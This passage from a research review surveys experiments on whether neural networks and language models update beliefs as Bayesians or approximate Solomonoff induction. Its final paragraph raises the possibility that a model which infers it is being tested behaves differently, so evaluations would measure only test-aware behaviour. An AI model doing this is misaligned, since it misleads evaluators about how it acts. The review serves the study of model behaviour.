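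They prove that the error can't be much larger than in this example. If the network's loss is $\eta$ above the minimum and a task makes up a fraction $w$ of training, the extra squared error on that task is at most roughly proportional to $\eta/w$. The average extra error, with each task weighted by its share of training, is only proportional to $\eta$. If the mix of tasks changes after training but no task becomes more than $C$ times as common, the bound is roughly proportional to $C\eta$.

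This helps explain how a model can do well on benchmarks and badly on unusual tasks, and gives developers a reason to add training data for tasks that are rare but important. It also weakens the case that training can approximate Solomonoff's predictor. Solomonoff's prior gives long programs very little weight, so a model with an average loss only 0.01 bits above the minimum could have a total squared error in the millions on a task generated by a 30-bit program. The exact predictor's total would be around ten. These are worst cases, and a real network may apply what it learned on common tasks to rare ones, but a low average loss doesn't show that it does.

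### Activations and weights

Bayesian updating could happen in a neural network's weights or in its activations, which are the temporary values it computes from its input. When a trained network reads a sequence of coin tosses, only its activations change. If its forecast moves from 1/2 to 2/3 as it reads, the updating happened in its activations. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it is the only kind of learning that the derivation covers.

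Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss. It ends with a single set of weights rather than a probability for every possible set. It may still favour simple functions over complicated ones that fit the data equally well, much as a prior would. Agarwal and colleagues claim only that their networks compute the right posterior in context, and explicitly do not claim a posterior over weights. The two claims are independent, because a non-Bayesian training method could still produce a network that updates perfectly in context.

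### Early experiments on in-context updating

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) tested the theory on small recurrent networks, which carry memory from one step to the next. The tests used ten prediction tasks and four slot-machine tasks, all simple enough for the Bayes-optimal strategy to be calculated. Each episode lasted 20 steps and used a new coin, slot machine or other source. After training, the networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from that of the Bayes-optimal agents, and separate training runs produced nearly the same behaviour. The slot-machine networks, which were trained on reward instead of log loss, learned when to explore.

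Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal memory states of the trained network and the Bayesian agent. They trained a second network to translate one agent's states into the other's, then checked whether the translated states produced the right outputs. The Bayesian agent could reproduce the trained network's behaviour very well, but the reverse didn't always work. They suspect that the trained network stores more information than it needs. The Bayesian agent stores only the totals, so it is in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, while the network may be in two different states. This comparison is weak evidence by itself, because even untrained networks scored well on it in the slot-machine tasks.

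Language models such as GPT-3 can pick up new tasks from a few examples in their input, which is called in-context learning. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that this ability comes from training on coherent documents. To predict the rest of a document, a model has to infer what the document is about, and it can infer what the examples in a prompt have in common in the same way. They tested this on artificial documents generated by mixtures of hidden Markov models, which are processes with a hidden state that changes at random and influences each visible symbol. Two kinds of network trained on these documents showed in-context learning.

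Some of their results fit an exact Bayesian account less well. Performance depended on the order of the examples, which wouldn't affect a Bayesian who believed the order carried no information. Models sometimes did better with no examples than with a few. Larger models learned better in context than smaller ones with the same training loss, so training loss doesn't determine how well a model updates on a prompt.

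Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, looked for the posterior inside a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. A Bayesian watching a hidden Markov process assigns a probability to each hidden state. With three hidden states, these probabilities correspond to a point in a triangle, and in one of the processes studied, the points that the Bayesian can reach form a fractal. The researchers trained a transformer only to predict the visible symbols and found a two-dimensional projection of its activations that closely reproduced the fractal. The match shows that the activations contain the posterior in a simple form, but it does not by itself show that the network uses the posterior to make forecasts.

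In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) applied the same training method to much broader tasks. They generated data by running random programs, with limits on length and running time, and trained networks to predict the output. They concluded that such data can teach a network universal prediction strategies. Ebtekar and colleagues list two extensions from 2026. Aditya Cowsik and colleagues evolve the program generator alongside the network. Peter Shaw and colleagues train a network to approximate a related principle, minimum description length, which prefers the hypothesis that allows the shortest total description of the data.

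### Checking forecasts against the exact posterior

Agarwal and colleagues made the comparison with Bayes' rule more precise, using tasks with a known posterior and far too many possible cases to memorise. In one task, a random rule pairs each of 20 symbols with a different partner. After seeing some of the pairs, a Bayesian predicting a new symbol's partner gives equal probability to each partner not yet used. In another task, every sequence comes from a new hidden Markov process with five states. The network receives a description of the process and must track the hidden state.

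They compared the entropy of each forecast, a measure in bits of how spread out its probabilities are, with that of the exact posterior. Two forecasts can have the same entropy and still disagree, so they also compared the full probabilities, which matched closely. For a small transformer with about 2.7 million weights, the average error in entropy was 0.003 bits on the pairing task and 0.000075 bits on the hidden-state task.

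The following results come from a separate comparison of a transformer, Mamba, an LSTM and a feedforward network. Mamba is a newer design that compresses its input into a running memory. An LSTM is an older recurrent network. The feedforward network has neither a running memory nor the transformer's mechanism for looking back at its input. The recall task is to remember 16 pairs of symbols and give the partner of any symbol on request.

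| Design | Error on pairing task (bits) | Error on hidden-state task (bits) | Correct on recall task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feedforward | 1.85 | 0.40 | not reported |

All four designs had the same target, so their very different results come from what each design can represent and learn. The pairing task is the easiest form of Bayesian updating, since the network only has to rule out partners it has already seen. The LSTM can do this, but it fails when it has to weigh evidence about a state that keeps changing. The transformer's error on the hidden-state task was hundreds of times larger here than in the main experiment, which used a version tuned for that task.

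*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) tests a harder skill, choosing between kinds of rule. The rules act on the numbers from 0 to 15. Half are rotations, which add a fixed number and wrap around after 15, and half are random one-to-one pairings. The first pair of numbers favours neither kind. If the rule is a rotation, the second pair is certain to fit the same rotation as the first, but under a random pairing the chance is only 1 in 15. A second pair that fits therefore raises the probability of a rotation from 0.5 to about 0.94, and a third raises it above 0.99.

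A transformer of about the same size learned to make this judgement with an average error of 0.12 bits. For rules defined by relationships alone, such as "applying the rule twice returns the original number", the error was only about 0.01 bits. In one run on rotations, the network made no visible progress for 80,000 steps and then improved suddenly, so someone who had tested it before then would have concluded that it couldn't do the task.

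### Whether training itself resembles Bayesian updating

These experiments used a fresh rule or process for almost every sequence. When the same tasks come up repeatedly in training, a network may memorise them. Suppose a designer trains a network on only two coins, one that lands heads 10% of the time and one that lands heads 90% of the time. After three heads in four tosses, the best forecast of heads on the next toss is about 0.89. A network that had learned to predict coins of any bias would forecast 2/3, and would have a higher training loss. But on a new coin that lands heads 60% of the time, a network that had memorised the two coins would eventually forecast heads with a probability of 0.9, like the misspecified agents with only a few coins on their lists.

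*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studied this choice in transformers trained on urn, regression and classification problems. Networks trained on few different tasks came to behave like the memorising Bayesian, whose prior covers only the training tasks, while those trained on many behaved like the generalising one. Networks trained on an intermediate number of tasks generalised at first and switched to memorising after more training.

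They explain the switch by treating training as an update on the two strategies:

$$\text{log odds on memorising} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta C$$

Here $N$ is the number of training steps, $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising strategy's training loss is, and $\Delta C$ is a penalty for its greater complexity, estimated by compressing the code and data it needs. Early in training, the penalty outweighs the advantage in loss, so training favours the simpler strategy. That advantage grows with $N$ and eventually exceeds the penalty, though this can take extremely long when there are very many tasks.

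With three parameters fitted to part of the data in each setting, including one inside $\Delta C$, the model predicted the networks' outputs very well, with an average correlation of 0.97 across many variations of the urn setting. It also predicted that the time before a network switches would grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks, which was mostly true. Still, any method that trades off training loss against complexity would behave similarly, so the fit doesn't show that gradient descent is computing a posterior. Wurgaft and colleagues say that whether in-context learning counts as Bayesian depends on one's assumptions. A network that outputs 2/3 after training on the two coins departs from the posterior for its training data, but counts as Bayesian if one adds a prior favouring simple strategies. This flexibility makes the theory useful for describing networks, but much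 less useful for predicting what an untested one will do.

One complication for the convergence claim is that wider networks were less biased toward simplicity and memorised more. Their greater capacity therefore brought them closer to the exact posterior for their training tasks, which would make them worse on new ones.

In a study that Sterkenburg discusses, Chris Mingard and colleagues found that networks with random weights favour simple functions even before training. Ebtekar and colleagues also cite a 2024 proof by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues that if you choose a wide network's weights at random, repeatedly, until it fits the training data, it is likely to compute a function that a much narrower network could compute. This procedure is Bayesian because it samples from a posterior whose prior is the distribution from which the weights are drawn, and experiments have found that it generalises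 well. But developers use gradient descent, and Ebtekar and colleagues say it is not yet known what the proof implies for practical training methods, or whether the bias towards simplicity favours all short programs.

The experimental evidence also has gaps. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) says existing accounts mostly concern feedforward networks and describe what simple structure emerges, but not when it emerges or how much compression occurs.

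### One hypothesis or many

Even a strong bias toward simplicity wouldn't make training equivalent to Solomonoff induction. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that, as tasks become more complex, the best network under the right size of penalty for large weights compresses the data about as well as the best single program, counting the program's own length. This result applies to training only if training finds the best network, which gradient descent may not do.

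The best single program is the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability, called the maximum a posteriori estimate. A full Bayesian averages over all the hypotheses instead, so the agent in the original urn example gives a second red ball a probability of 0.68. A learner that kept only the leading hypothesis would give it 0.80, and its expected loss on the next draw would be about 0.06 bits higher. This difference shrinks as evidence accumulates, so keeping one hypothesis could be reasonable for a learner with limited memory. The difference matters more if a less probable hypothesis predicts a disaster, as in Bengio's drug example.

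A trained network can nevertheless average over a coin's possible biases in context, even though its weights encode a single hypothesis about how to predict. "Add one to the number of heads, add two to the number of tosses, and divide" is one short program, and it gives the correct Bayesian forecast for a uniform prior. Training that finds one good program can therefore be enough to produce Bayesian updating on the kinds of task the network was trained on. But the network doesn't average over alternative programs, so it has no comparable protection if this one is wrong for a new kind of task.

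### Inputs unlike the training data

The training loss doesn't constrain a network's forecasts on sequences that never occur in training. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that this holds even for networks trained on the output of random programs. Such a network could fit all its training data and still do anything on a new input. If it forecasts well on new inputs, its design and training method must also favour the right kind of continuation.

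In Agarwal and colleagues' hidden-state experiment, a transformer's design affected how accurate it remained on sequences longer than those it was trained on. They trained transformers on sequences of 20 steps and tested them on sequences of up to 50. The standard version's average error rose only to 0.029 bits. In another version, they switched off the top two layers' ability to look back at earlier symbols, and the error went from below 0.002 bits at 20 steps to 1.79 bits at 50. Testing only at the training length would have suggested that both versions had learned accurate Bayesian updating.

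Dalal and colleagues found a different limit when they changed the symbols. Bayes' rule gives equivalent answers whether a task uses the numbers 0 to 15 or arbitrary symbols that stand for them, if the reader has the key. The researchers assigned new symbols for each sequence and put a key at the beginning. The network then failed completely to recognise rotations, with an average error of 1.28 bits. It succeeded on a task of this kind when the arbitrary symbols kept the same meanings throughout training, so the numerals weren't essential. The network seems to have difficulty reading the key and doing the arithmetic together. Networks over 100 times larger also failed, so more capacity didn't bring the network closer to Bayes' rule, at least in this experiment.

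### Training for reward after training for prediction

After language models have learned to predict text, developers usually train them further with reinforcement learning. This training maximises reward instead of minimising log loss, so the derivation no longer applies. Mikulik and colleagues' slot-machine networks show that training for reward can still produce Bayes-optimal behaviour, if the reward is the quantity a Bayesian would maximise. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) changes the training procedure to produce agents that are sensitive to risk, or that act differently when they recognise that they lack knowledge. A Bayes-optimal agent does neither, because it maximises expected reward and treats unfamiliar situations as though it knew the relevant probabilities.

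Even an ordinary reward can change what a network's outputs mean. Suppose a developer rewards the network trained on coins of every kind with one point for each correct guess. After three heads in four tosses, the network earns an average of 5/9 of a point if it guesses heads two thirds of the time, and 2/3 of a point if it always guesses heads. Training will therefore push its probability of saying "heads" from 2/3 towards 1. The network still has to use the evidence to decide which guess is better, so its activations may still represent the correct posterior, but its output probabilities no longer show it. If the developer instead asked the network to state a probability and scored the answer by squared error, 2/3 would again be the best answer.

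## How far language models update as Bayesians when tested

General-purpose language models learn from internet text, and nobody can write down the prior that this text supplies. So researchers usually can't compare a model's forecast with the exact posterior, as they can for a small network trained on simulated coin flips. They can still check whether the model's forecasts are consistent with one another, which doesn't require knowing its prior, or set problems so simple that almost any reasonable prior leads to the same answer.

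### Forecasts that drift

After heads, heads, tails, heads, a Bayesian with a uniform prior over a coin's bias forecasts heads with a probability of 2/3. Another head would raise the forecast to 5/7 and a tail would lower it to 4/7, so the average forecast it expects to make after the next toss is

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{5}{7} + \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{4}{7} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

A Bayesian agent's current forecast equals the average forecast it expects to make after its next observation, because an agent that expected its forecast to rise should raise it now. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The urn agent that moves from 0.5 to 0.6 after a red ball and to 0.2 after a blue one lacks this property, since its expected credence after the draw is 0.4.

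Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this property in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They gave language models 50 tosses of a coin and had them continue the sequence, drawing each new toss from the model's own forecast. These generated tosses add no information about the coin, so the average forecast over many continuations should stay where it started. They imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a model to fill in the rest. If the forecasts drift, the model's estimate for a patient depends on whether it fills in that patient's result first or last.

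Over 25 made-up coin tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, but GPT-4 fell outside it on two of the three coins. Over 100 tosses, more models fell outside the range. Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3 clearly failed when the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a simple medical task written in words. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

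Small slips could explain some of the failures on long continuations. A model with a 1% chance of going off course at each toss would have a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 tosses. The researchers make the same point, which is why they relied mostly on short continuations.

The test can also be too easy, because an agent that never changes its forecast passes it. Falck and colleagues therefore measured how quickly each model's uncertainty about the coin's bias shrank. A Bayesian's uncertainty roughly halves each time the number of tosses quadruples. The uncertainty of Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly, while Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to follow instructions, which may be why they did worse on the coins than the older GPT-3. All these models date from 2023 or earlier.

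### What an order effect costs

A Bayesian who knows that a series of tosses comes from one coin makes the same forecast whatever the order of the results. Language models' forecasts often change with the order. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that this rules out exact Bayesian updating, but argue that it is more useful to ask how much the inconsistency increases log loss.

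Suppose a model has seen three heads and a tail, and forecasts heads with a probability of 0.60 if the tail came first and 0.72 if it came last. The Bayesian forecast is 2/3 either way. The model is inconsistent, but its average log loss is only about 0.012 bits higher than the Bayesian's. Nearly all of this difference is due to the order effect, because the average of the model's two forecasts, 0.66, is very close to 2/3.

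Chlon and colleagues measured this extra loss in Qwen2.5, a family of open models, after mixing 1% random guessing into the forecasts to rule out extreme ones. After 256 tosses, the extra loss on the next toss was 0.020 bits for the model with 7 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts) and 0.011 bits for the one with 14 billion.

They also checked whether a simpler method would explain the forecasts equally well. A predictor that just repeats the observed frequencies gives zero probability to any symbol it hasn't seen. The models' forecasts, averaged over orderings, gave such symbols some probability, and with few examples they were much closer to the Bayesian's forecasts than to the simple predictor's. With 256 examples, the Bayesian and the simple predictor agree too closely for the test to distinguish them.

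These results are compatible with those of Falck and colleagues. A model can forecast the next toss of a real sequence well, yet its predictions can still drift when it continues a sequence on its own. A small extra loss per toss can also add up. If it stayed at 0.020 bits, the model's total extra loss would reach 20 bits after 1,000 tosses, whereas the total for a Bayesian mixture that included the better predictor would eventually stop growing.

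### Predictable changes of mind

Coins are a long way from the questions people ask language models. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied the same idea to forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, opinions posted for debate on Reddit, and decisions on whether a conference would accept a paper. A second model read each model's reasoning and rated, from 0 to 1, how strongly it favoured a claim at the beginning and at the end. The researchers then fitted a line to the changes:

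$$\text{change in belief} = M \times \text{starting belief} + \text{constant} + \text{error}$$

$M$ is zero if a model's starting belief does not predict how that belief will change. If $M$ is 0.2, a model that starts at 0.8 will on average move 0.1 further upward than one that starts at 0.3. He and colleagues call a positive score belief entrenchment. They found it in models from the GPT, Llama, DeepSeek and Gemini families, in all three domains, and even when they instructed the model to challenge its own view.

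The score is an imperfect test of Bayesian updating. A model that never changed its credences would score zero despite being completely entrenched. A perfect Bayesian could also score above zero if its starting credences were too close to 0.5. If events it rated at 0.7 happened 90% of the time, and those it rated at 0.3 happened 10% of the time, good evidence would usually push it further in the direction it already leaned. In that case, though, higher scores should tend to go with more accurate final answers. He and colleagues found that higher scores went with lower accuracy on questions with known answers, which fits entrenchment better.

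### Whether a model's credences fit together

The simplest test of coherence is whether a model's probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 1. Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2023) and Daniel Paleka and colleagues (2025) found that larger models break logical and probabilistic axioms less often than smaller ones. But Fluri's team found that GPT-4 followed Bayes' rule no better than GPT-3.5.

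A model can pass such tests and still update badly, as the urn agent does. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, therefore tested whether a model's posteriors follow from its own priors and likelihoods. In one example, they measured the probability a model gives to "Jane Austen" and to "William Shakespeare" as someone's favourite author. They then measured the probability of a stated preference for "social observers" after each name. Finally, they put the preference first and measured the probabilities of the two names again. If the preference is four times as probable after Austen's name as after Shakespeare's, putting it first should multiply the model's odds of Austen over Shakespeare by four.

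They made 6,460 comparisons of this kind for each model and calculated how closely the actual changes in log odds tracked the changes implied by the model's own likelihoods. The table compares a small and a large model from each of five families.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Correlation | Gradient | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.6 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.35 → 0.33 | 64% → 68% |
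| Pythia | 0.21 → 12 | 0.51 → 0.68 | 0.34 → 0.40 | 64% → 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 → 10 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.30 → 0.35 | 70% → 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 → 8 | 0.66 → 0.74 | 0.38 → 0.46 | 74% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 → 15 | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.39 → 0.48 | 74% → 76% |

A perfect Bayesian would score 1 for both correlation and gradient. The gradient is how far the model moves as a fraction of how far it should. A model that always moved a tenth of the proper distance would still have a correlation of 1, so a high correlation alone isn't enough. An agent that started at 0.5 would move to about 0.66 after a red ball if it had the highest gradient in the table, and to 0.60 if it had the lowest. By one estimate, people in urn experiments also move to about 0.66. The match may be a coincidence, because random noise in a model's likelihoods would also lower its gradient, and Imran and colleagues suspect that the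 improbable wording of their evidence lowers it too.

### The trend with size

Imran and colleagues' results are directly relevant to the claim that agents become more Bayesian as they become more capable. Across the models they tested, the correlation score rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters (r = 0.906). It also rose with scores on four of six standard benchmarks, including tests of advanced science and mathematics. It tended to rise with the amount of training too, but that trend was too weak to be statistically significant.

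This evidence supports the convergence claim, but it covers a narrow range of systems. The series ends in mid-2025, with models of under 15 billion parameters trained only to predict text. The leading systems of 2026 have also been trained extensively for reward, which may change how they update. Imran and colleagues warn against extrapolating to larger or further-trained models. Even their best model updated in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time.

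Other tests give mixed results on whether larger or newer models are more Bayesian. The larger Qwen2.5 model predicted coin flips better than the smaller one, but GPT-4 drifted more than GPT-3, and Fluri's team found no improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suggest that this last result reflects how the errors were scored, because a measure based on error size can penalise a model for more confident predictions. If so, whether models appear to be becoming more Bayesian depends partly on the measure.

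### Learning what a user wants

Linlu Qiu and colleagues tested language models as assistants that help a simulated user choose flights over several rounds. Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price. The user gives each feature a weight that the assistant can't see and has to infer. A Bayesian assistant assigns a probability to each possible set of weights and updates these probabilities after every round, but the language models did not update this way over several rounds.

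Qiu's team then trained models to imitate the Bayesian assistant and reported that this taught them to reason with probabilities. The obvious alternative is to train a model on the recommendations of an oracle that knows the user's weights. In theory, enough oracle examples should also produce Bayesian forecasts, for the same reason that training on simulated coins does. But early in a conversation, the oracle's recommendations depend on facts the model cannot know. The Bayesian assistant should be easier to learn from because its recommendations depend only on what the model has also seen.

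*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) re-examines the original model and the two trained versions. The title suggests that the models' remaining errors come more from their beliefs about the user than from how they act on those beliefs.

Asking good questions is harder than learning from answers. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, on finding a hidden circuit described by 24 bits. The model asked the most informative question only 30% of the time. After 18 turns, the answers it had received seem to have been enough to identify the circuit in 45% of 3,397 episodes, but it named the right circuit in only 0.2% of them, so it failed to use evidence it had already collected. When choosing which pairs of films to ask a user about, it picked the most informative pair 0.2% of the time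 and opened with the same pair in 38% of episodes.

The researchers also trained smaller models to imitate Llama, and these had the lowest prediction loss of all the student models in the study because Llama's questions were the easiest to predict, not because they were the best questions. A model with low log loss imitates its training data well, so its behaviour is only as Bayesian as the behaviour in that data.

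*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied Imran and colleagues' measure to models playing games. In early rounds, the models' internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much better than the beliefs they stated. As play went on, updates became smaller and less Bayesian.

### The dispute over Solomonoff induction

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, deny that language models approximate Solomonoff's predictor, but Ebtekar and colleagues argue there is evidence that frontier systems roughly do.

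Zenil's team base their argument on the training objective, log loss, which rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training text and gives no extra weight to shorter programs. Using more computation on the same objective improves the match, but the model is still matching those frequencies.

Ebtekar and colleagues could accept most of this, because they too think that training data alone can't produce a preference for short programs. They look for its source in the network's design and training method. They cite Arthur Jacot, who found that, under certain assumptions, one measure of the size of a network's weights is closely related to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. But they say nobody knows whether practical training minimises that measure. They call the evidence preliminary and report no new tests of language models.

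Some supporters, Jun Wan and Lingrui Mei, go further and claim that minimising log loss itself approximates Solomonoff induction. Zenil and colleagues reply that a later version of the argument assumes the point in dispute, that the model's prior is already close to Solomonoff's.

### Testing models against short programs

Nobody can compute Solomonoff's forecasts, so any test needs a substitute. Zenil and colleagues used 177,591 small programs that each print an endless sequence of the digits 0, 1 and 2. Their reference predictor gives shorter programs more weight. "Print 1 forever" takes 3.58 bits to specify, and a rule based on the last two digits takes 20.43 bits, so the first gets about 117,000 times the weight of the second.

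The researchers gave a further 10% of the weight to a predictor that counts how often each digit has appeared and ignores all patterns. The regret bound guarantees that the whole mixture never falls more than 3.32 bits behind this digit counter. They then tested 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on 24-digit sequences. Every version fell more than 3.32 bits behind the digit counter on its worst sequence. The best trailed by 4.5 bits, the median by 36.5 and the worst by 128.

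These numbers are less damaging than they look, because the limit of 3.32 bits follows from the researchers' choice of a 10% weight. Solomonoff's predictor would give the digit counter a weight that depends on the length of its program. If the program were 40 bits long, the limit would be about 40 bits, which is more than the median model's deficit. Zenil and colleagues recognise that a model could have a larger limit, so they treat whether the deficit stops growing as decisive.

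Over 256 digits, the deficit levelled off at 7 to 13 bits for three models, as it would for a mixture, and kept growing for three others. This continued growth is the paper's best evidence against the approximation, though 256 digits are too few to show that it would never stop. The three models whose deficits levelled off also put the most probability on symbols other than the three digits. The test ignores that probability, so their good results may be partly due to the method.

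A further test was whether each model's forecasts could come from any weighting of the 177,591 programs. They usually couldn't, because the models gave some probability to sequences that none of the programs prints. But Solomonoff's own predictor would fail this test for the same reason, since it includes many other programs.

Zenil and colleagues also tested whether scores changed with model size. A model scores 0 if it favours short programs as much as the reference does, and 1 if it ignores program length. As the models grew, the score fell from 1.42 to 0.08 in the Qwen3.5 family but rose from 0.70 to 1.63 in the gemma-4 family. Putting a space after each digit removed most of the improvement in Qwen3.5 below the largest size, and moved one gemma model from 2.47 to −1.74. They conclude that neither result establishes an effect of size, and note that a study of only one family would have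 reported a clean trend.

The denial is also limited in scope. Zenil and colleagues say that the newest commercial systems, including Fable and Astra, are no longer purely statistical because they now build and test explicit models such as programs. They consider these systems better candidates for this kind of induction.

A more convincing test of the approximation would fix the programming language in advance, since Sterkenburg objects that any computable predictor counts as an approximation in some language. Models would have to prefer the shorter of two programs that fit equally well, even on sequences unlike their training data and regardless of how the digits are written. The total prediction loss they accumulate beyond that of each short program would also have to level off. If it kept growing over thousands of symbols, in larger models as well as small ones, that would be strong evidence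 against the approximation.

Even then, the two sides might disagree about what to measure. Ebtekar and colleagues define simplicity relative to the information a learner already has. A model trained on much of the internet might reasonably predict that a string of digits will turn into a date or a sentence. A test that measures program length without that background would count this prediction as an error.

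### Which probabilities govern behaviour

Researchers have estimated a model's credences from the probabilities it gives to words, the numbers it states, another model's rating of its reasoning, and its internal activity. These measures can disagree, as they did in the games. Imran et al. doubt that the probability of a phrase accurately reflects the beliefs a model acts on. A model may give "prefers social observers" a low probability because few people would use that wording, even if the model treats the claim as plausible. He et al. used a second model as a judge because they consider both word probabilities and stated confidence unreliable.

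An agent's bets reveal its credences only to someone who already knows what the agent wants, and nobody knows this about a trained network. For example, a model might say it is 80% sure of H but refuse to pay £0.70 for a ticket that returns £1 if H is true. It may not be using 0.8 to make the choice, or it may have learned from training to avoid gambling.

Better updating could make testing harder. Imran and colleagues point out that a model that draws good inferences from subtle clues may also infer that it is being tested, in which case researchers would be measuring how it behaves when it believes it is being tested.
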